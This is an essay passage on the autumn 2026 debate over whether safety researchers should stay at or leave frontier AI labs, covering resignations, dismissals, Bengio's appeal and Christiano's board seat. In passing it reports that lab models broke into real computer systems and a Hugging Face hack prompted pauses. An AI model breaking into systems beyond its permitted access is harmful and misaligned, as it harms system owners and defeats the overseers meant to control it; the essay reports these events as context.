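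Wentworth explained why a person who expects AI to kill everyone should turn the money down, while Kulveit explained why a field that depends on people doing so will gradually fill with people who don't. Ngo's lab history fits Kulveit's account better, since few of the people in it seem to have thought they were trading lives for money.

Ngo answered that he hoped to reach a few people who were close to being able to behave as Wentworth described, not to reform the whole community. He thought a small group that gave credit for restraint would achieve more in the long run than a large one that did not. The early rationalists had also been a small group. He conceded that the wider community had taken little notice of Ben Hoffman, who had criticised OpenAI in 2017, and that this was some evidence for Kulveit's view.

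Giving credit for restraint is difficult because anyone can claim to have kept quiet about a brilliant idea. One reader suggested publishing a cryptographic hash of the idea, which its author could match to the full text once others had discovered it. Another had considered this but decided that proving an idea was any good would take too much writing, and perhaps experiments. A third said that having the idea is only a small part of advancing capabilities. Someone else proposed that it might be easier to assign blame for visible harm, and to estimate numerically how much each decision had sped up the race. Ngo has supplied much of the history needed for such an estimate, but he hasn't supplied the numbers.

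## Whether to stay in or leave the labs: the argument of autumn 2026

Kulveit had pointed out that people win an audience by leaving a lab rather than by never joining one. On 8 September 2026 Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old researcher who had worked at OpenAI and then Anthropic, announced on X that he was quitting the industry. Over the following weeks people in AI safety argued about whether others should quit too or could do more good by staying.

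### The resignations and dismissals

Coxon had spent three years researching how to train models, all but four months at OpenAI. "Neither company is acting responsibly," he wrote of OpenAI and Anthropic. According to The Next Web's *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* (2026), he thought the labs' safety work was too weak for the pressure it was under, though he did not call it fake. He also thought private companies should not decide on their own whether to develop such powerful AI. Fortune (2026) quotes him as saying that OpenAI's staff "have not deeply internalized the civilizational stakes". He said Anthropic's staff understood the stakes but were locked in a race.

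In an interview for Axios' *Anthropic whistleblower gave up his equity to leave the company* (2026), Coxon said he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to outlast its competitors, but he feared that it would have to cut corners if the race continued. He left two months before any of his Anthropic shares would have vested, although he still had shares in OpenAI.

Evan Hubinger, who was at MIRI in 2021 and now leads alignment science at Anthropic, wrote the next day that Coxon was right. He put the chance that AI would kill everyone within a decade above 10%. He believed Anthropic was trying its best, but said it had no plan yet for aligning a superintelligence and was not clearly on track to find one. Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026) reports that Samuel Marks, who leads Anthropic's work on scalable oversight, also backed Coxon.

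Joe Benton had left Anthropic's safety team in late August to join METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI companies' systems. Coxon's resignation prompted him to explain his decision sooner than he had planned. In *Why I left Anthropic’s safety team to hold AI companies accountable*, Benton (2026) argued that nobody would find the political will to restrain AI while no one outside the companies could see its most advanced systems. He wanted to show that independent checks were possible.

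By 1 October OpenAI had dismissed three of its safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. In a statement printed in CBS News' *OpenAI parts ways with 3 researchers it says mishandled sensitive information*, the company said its investigation had confirmed that they mishandled sensitive information, and that they had broken "the trust essential to our work".

The researchers disputed this in a letter to OpenAI's safety oversight groups. ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026), an Associated Press report of 9 October, gives both accounts. Korbak wrote that OpenAI had objected to how he communicated with METR, which it had brought in to investigate the Hugging Face hack. He said that talking to METR was his job. Balesni had been working with other companies on keeping AI systems open to monitoring and, according to the letter, took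 care to remove sensitive details before sharing anything. He believed OpenAI had fired the three for putting safety ahead of its short-term interests. OpenAI answered that the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out" but did not say exactly what the researchers had done. Outsiders cannot decide between these accounts without seeing what the three shared.

On 8 October Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning, the method behind today's AI, publicly asked safety-minded staff to leave. *If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies* (Bengio, 2026) was addressed to the researchers he had trained and those who had built on his work. He wrote that he was not judging people who stayed, and asked them to consider honestly whether they wanted to be part of an effort that might be pushing humanity towards the brink.

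### Who would take their place

According to Benton, his former colleagues believed that less conscientious people would take their places if they stopped, but that they might take part in enormous harm if they carried on. Scott Alexander had made the same argument about whole companies in 2022, and employees were now applying it to their own jobs. One LessWrong commenter had guessed that a campaign that shamed only some of the worried researchers into quitting would slow AI by about 1%.

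Bengio agreed that insiders have far more information and resources than the public. But he thought their safety work was not slowing the race enough, partly because it sometimes conflicted with the companies' main goal of releasing the next model. He also rejected the claim that America, or one particular company, had to reach self-improving AI first, since no country or company was prepared to build it safely. If he is right about that, it matters much less whether a careful person or a careless one holds a given job. Nate Soares had reasoned similarly about OpenAI in 2022.

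The argument that anyone who leaves will be replaced is stronger for some jobs than for others. Anthropic is rich enough to hire another researcher to train its models, so Coxon's absence probably delays it little. It would have much more trouble replacing half of its alignment staff at once, because few people have their experience. Each of a hundred employees could therefore truthfully say that leaving alone would change little, even though together they may be keeping the company's safety work going. Ngo had found the same weakness in arguments about marginal effects.

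Safety researchers also have to consider what their work does for the company. One LessWrong commenter thought that most safety work on current systems did harm unless it could be extended to superintelligence. The commenter argued that such work slightly sped up the release of stronger models, which used up the time remaining, and that it solved the visible problems but left the hidden ones. That is too sweeping for the whole field. Work like Balesni's, meant to keep AI systems open to monitoring, could help outsiders restrain a company, whereas work that makes a chatbot more reliable mostly helps the company sell it. Researchers doing these two kinds of work therefore have different reasons to stay, even if they have the same job title.

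### Pay, friends and the wish to keep working

An earlier post, *Why I think it's net harmful to do technical safety research*, had warned that managers can order employees to do research they never signed up for and fire them if they refuse. It also argued that people lose perspective when they work long hours among colleagues on similar pay. The post objected as well to "safety-washing", in which a lab uses its safety research to recruit idealistic capabilities researchers, lobby politicians and reassure customers. On this view, safety researchers contribute to the race even when their research is good, because the company benefits from their reputation.

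In a statement to TIME that Bengio quotes, Coxon similarly described an "atmosphere of almost resignation" inside the labs, in which people accepted the race and concentrated on making their own work as safe as possible. He told Axios that people sometimes seemed excessively paranoid about OpenAI and China, which helped them justify pushing ahead. He had just left these colleagues and his account may be unkind to them, but Benton's more sympathetic account is close to his.

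Bengio's best evidence about biased judgement was his own career. He wrote that he had played down his colleagues' warnings for years because he could not face the idea that his life's work might do harm. He had told himself that any catastrophe was remote and that others would find a solution in time. ChatGPT changed his mind, and he now wonders whether the world would be better off if he and his colleagues had listened to the early warnings. But Bengio was a university professor at the time, so people can reason this way without a lab salary, and leaving a lab may not be enough to stop it.

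Bengio also stood to gain from his appeal. He runs LawZero, a non-profit he founded to build AI that is safe by design, and he told readers that it lacked time "and people like you". The governments of Canada and Germany had just committed more than $200 million to its work. His interest does not make his argument wrong, but anyone who joined LawZero on his advice would still be building AI, relying on his confidence that this kind will stay under control.

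A commenter on the EA Forum had suggested precautions for people who took jobs at labs anyway. They could live on much less than their salary and save the rest so that they could afford to leave, keep most of their friendships outside the company, and announce in advance which events would make them reconsider and which would make them resign. The commenter was open to the argument that no such precaution works. Outsiders can at least check public commitments, which is why Ngo had asked for something similar.

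### Refusing the work and waiting to be fired

Around the time of Coxon's announcement, a LessWrong writer pleaded with lab employees not to resign. The writer wanted them to refuse any work they thought harmful and see whether the company fired them. If the company as a whole was doing harm, the writer argued, employees should refuse all work until it changed, for example by stopping its training runs.

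The writer expected refusing work to hurt the company more than resigning would. Its leaders present themselves as thoughtful people doing their best, and many talented employees join for that reason. If managers fired a respected colleague for refusing work on moral grounds, the rest of the team would trust them less, and newspapers would have a better story. If managers negotiated instead, something in the company would change and other employees would see that refusing was possible. A person who resigns makes room for a replacement with less moral courage. The writer also thought refusal was more convincing because it puts a person's prospects at risk, as few investors or employers want someone who might stop working one day. The writer noted that Daniel Kokotajlo had won trust this way when he risked a lot of money by refusing to sign an agreement with OpenAI.

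Oliver Habryka and others doubted that companies would cooperate. A lab can afford to give a troublesome employee a harmless job, ignore them, and wait for a mistake that makes firing them look reasonable. People who resign can choose when to leave and how to explain it. Another commenter pointed out that safety staff are rarely asked to do anything that would make a clear headline. If they object to the company's general direction, the company can say that they simply refused to work.

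It was also hard to know who had kept to the plan. Outsiders can see that someone has left, but they cannot verify that someone who stays is refusing certain tasks, arguing with managers and giving away their salary, and these things are easy to rationalise. One respondent had joined OpenAI committed to doing nothing harmful, including capabilities work, and had managed it. But this person had an unusually relaxed manager and an established reputation, and said the company's culture had been different then.

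Korbak, Wang and Balesni had not refused to work, so their dismissal does not directly test the plan, but it does show one of the plan's weaknesses. The writer had imagined a headline saying that a company fired someone for refusing to help with capabilities. OpenAI gave a different reason, and much of the public dispute was about who had handled which information properly. Even if the researchers' account is entirely correct, they had to argue about the reason the company gave.

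### Christiano's return to OpenAI

Paul Christiano instead joined the board of the OpenAI Foundation that autumn. The foundation says that it controls OpenAI's business and that the Safety and Security Committee, on which Christiano now serves, is a committee of its board.

He explained his decision on LessWrong. He thought AI might soon take over the whole of AI research, and that six months of this could bring more progress in algorithms than the nearly ten years since the invention of the transformer. He expected people to lose control of a superintelligence permanently if they built one without much better alignment. He put the risk at 4% over the next year and 15% over the next three. He did not think OpenAI or the rest of the industry was on track to make the risk acceptable, but he believed one company could do a lot alone by slowing down when necessary and publishing evidence about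 its risks. He said he was neither endorsing nor criticising OpenAI's safety practices, and asked people to judge the company by behaviour they could verify from outside.

Under an agreement with California's attorney general, the committee can halt the release of a model even when OpenAI's own risk thresholds would allow it. Commenters on LessWrong doubted that this power was enough. One argued that most of the danger comes from training a model and using it inside the company, before any release. Another noted that the foundation's board and the company's board had nearly the same members, including Altman, though Christiano would sit only on the foundation's. The formal power of OpenAI's earlier board had also had little effect in practice, since Altman soon returned after the board removed him in November 2023.

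A critic who had also once been affiliated with OpenAI gave up membership of Constellation, the Berkeley research centre, in response. The critic thought that ties to OpenAI had led safety researchers, including Christiano and the critic, to behave with less integrity, and that by joining the board Christiano was committing himself not to talk honestly about AI companies. A milder respondent saw a reasonable division of labour, in which some thoughtful people enter powerful institutions and lose their public voice while others stay independent. Someone else asked why everyone accepted that one person couldn't do both.

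Christiano had softened the tone of his statement because he was now a director, though one reader still found it starker than his earlier writing. His Toronto lecture in November showed that being a director has not stopped him from warning about AI in general, but criticising a particular decision by OpenAI would be a harder test.

Another exchange under his statement complicates the case for leaving. A commenter who trusted Christiano to resign and say why, if the seat proved useless, was troubled that he had presumably signed a non-disparagement agreement when he left OpenAI in 2021. Christiano confirmed that he had signed the standard agreement and had never mentioned it publicly. The commenter found his explanation reasonable. For several years, OpenAI asked departing employees to sign such agreements, which limited the freedom to speak that people usually give as a reason to leave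 a lab.

### What insiders and leavers changed

There is little public evidence that safety staff changed a major decision from inside. The clearest decisions to stop work followed accidents. Huamani (2026) reports in *Anthropic researcher's resignation sends warning about the dangers of AI development* that OpenAI and Anthropic both paused some tests that summer after their models had broken into real computer systems. OpenAI also paused parts of its frontier development, according to Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026). OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, wrote that no lab had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to go on "scaling at maximum speed for much longer". Pachocki has real authority inside the company, but the pause came after the Hugging Face hack, and nobody has shown that his colleagues' arguments would have brought it about without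 the hack.

Anthropic is a less encouraging case. It employs many of the field's best alignment researchers, yet The Next Web notes that in February 2026 it abandoned a unilateral commitment in its scaling policy. Safety staff may have prevented worse decisions that outsiders never heard about. Holden Karnofsky's defenders said the same about his years on OpenAI's board, and the claim is just as hard to check at Anthropic.

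The public effects of leaving are easier to see. *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet* (Lichtenberg, 2026) compares Coxon's resignation with earlier ones. Jan Leike's post on leaving OpenAI in May 2024 had 6.1 million views, and Mrinank Sharma's on leaving Anthropic in February 2026 had about 1 million in two days. Coxon's post passed 100 million within days. Within about 48 hours, the Republican senator Ted Cruz had called the risk "scary as hell", and a former British Treasury minister had called for a treaty on superintelligence.

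Timing probably explains much of the response to Coxon's resignation. Lichtenberg points out that Americans had turned against data centres earlier in the year, and 64% said in one poll that building them rapidly was not a good thing, so Coxon found an audience that already distrusted the industry. Lichtenberg also describes the "availability cascade", in which a claim seems more plausible because people keep repeating it, whether or not it is true. A LessWrong commenter added that the Wall Street Journal had an article about Coxon ready, which suggested that Coxon had arranged the coverage in advance. Someone who resigned later with the same message might not get the same response.

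Attention also doesn't necessarily change decisions. Amodei called for slower development that September, but by then he also had the summer's hacks and his own employees' letter to consider, so it is hard to know how much Coxon influenced him. Bengio reports that Altman and Amodei gave speeches very similar to his own to the UN Security Council soon afterwards, and complains that they had still done too little about the danger they described.

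The most specific result of Coxon's resignation was Hubinger's reply. Journalists reported it widely because he still worked at Anthropic and was responsible for the problem he said the company had not solved. Some people on LessWrong had argued that safety staff who favour a ban on superintelligence should say so publicly while still employed, though others doubted that a ban was the best thing to push for. Hubinger publicly estimated the danger under his own name, but only after a colleague had quit, and he did not call for a ban or resign.
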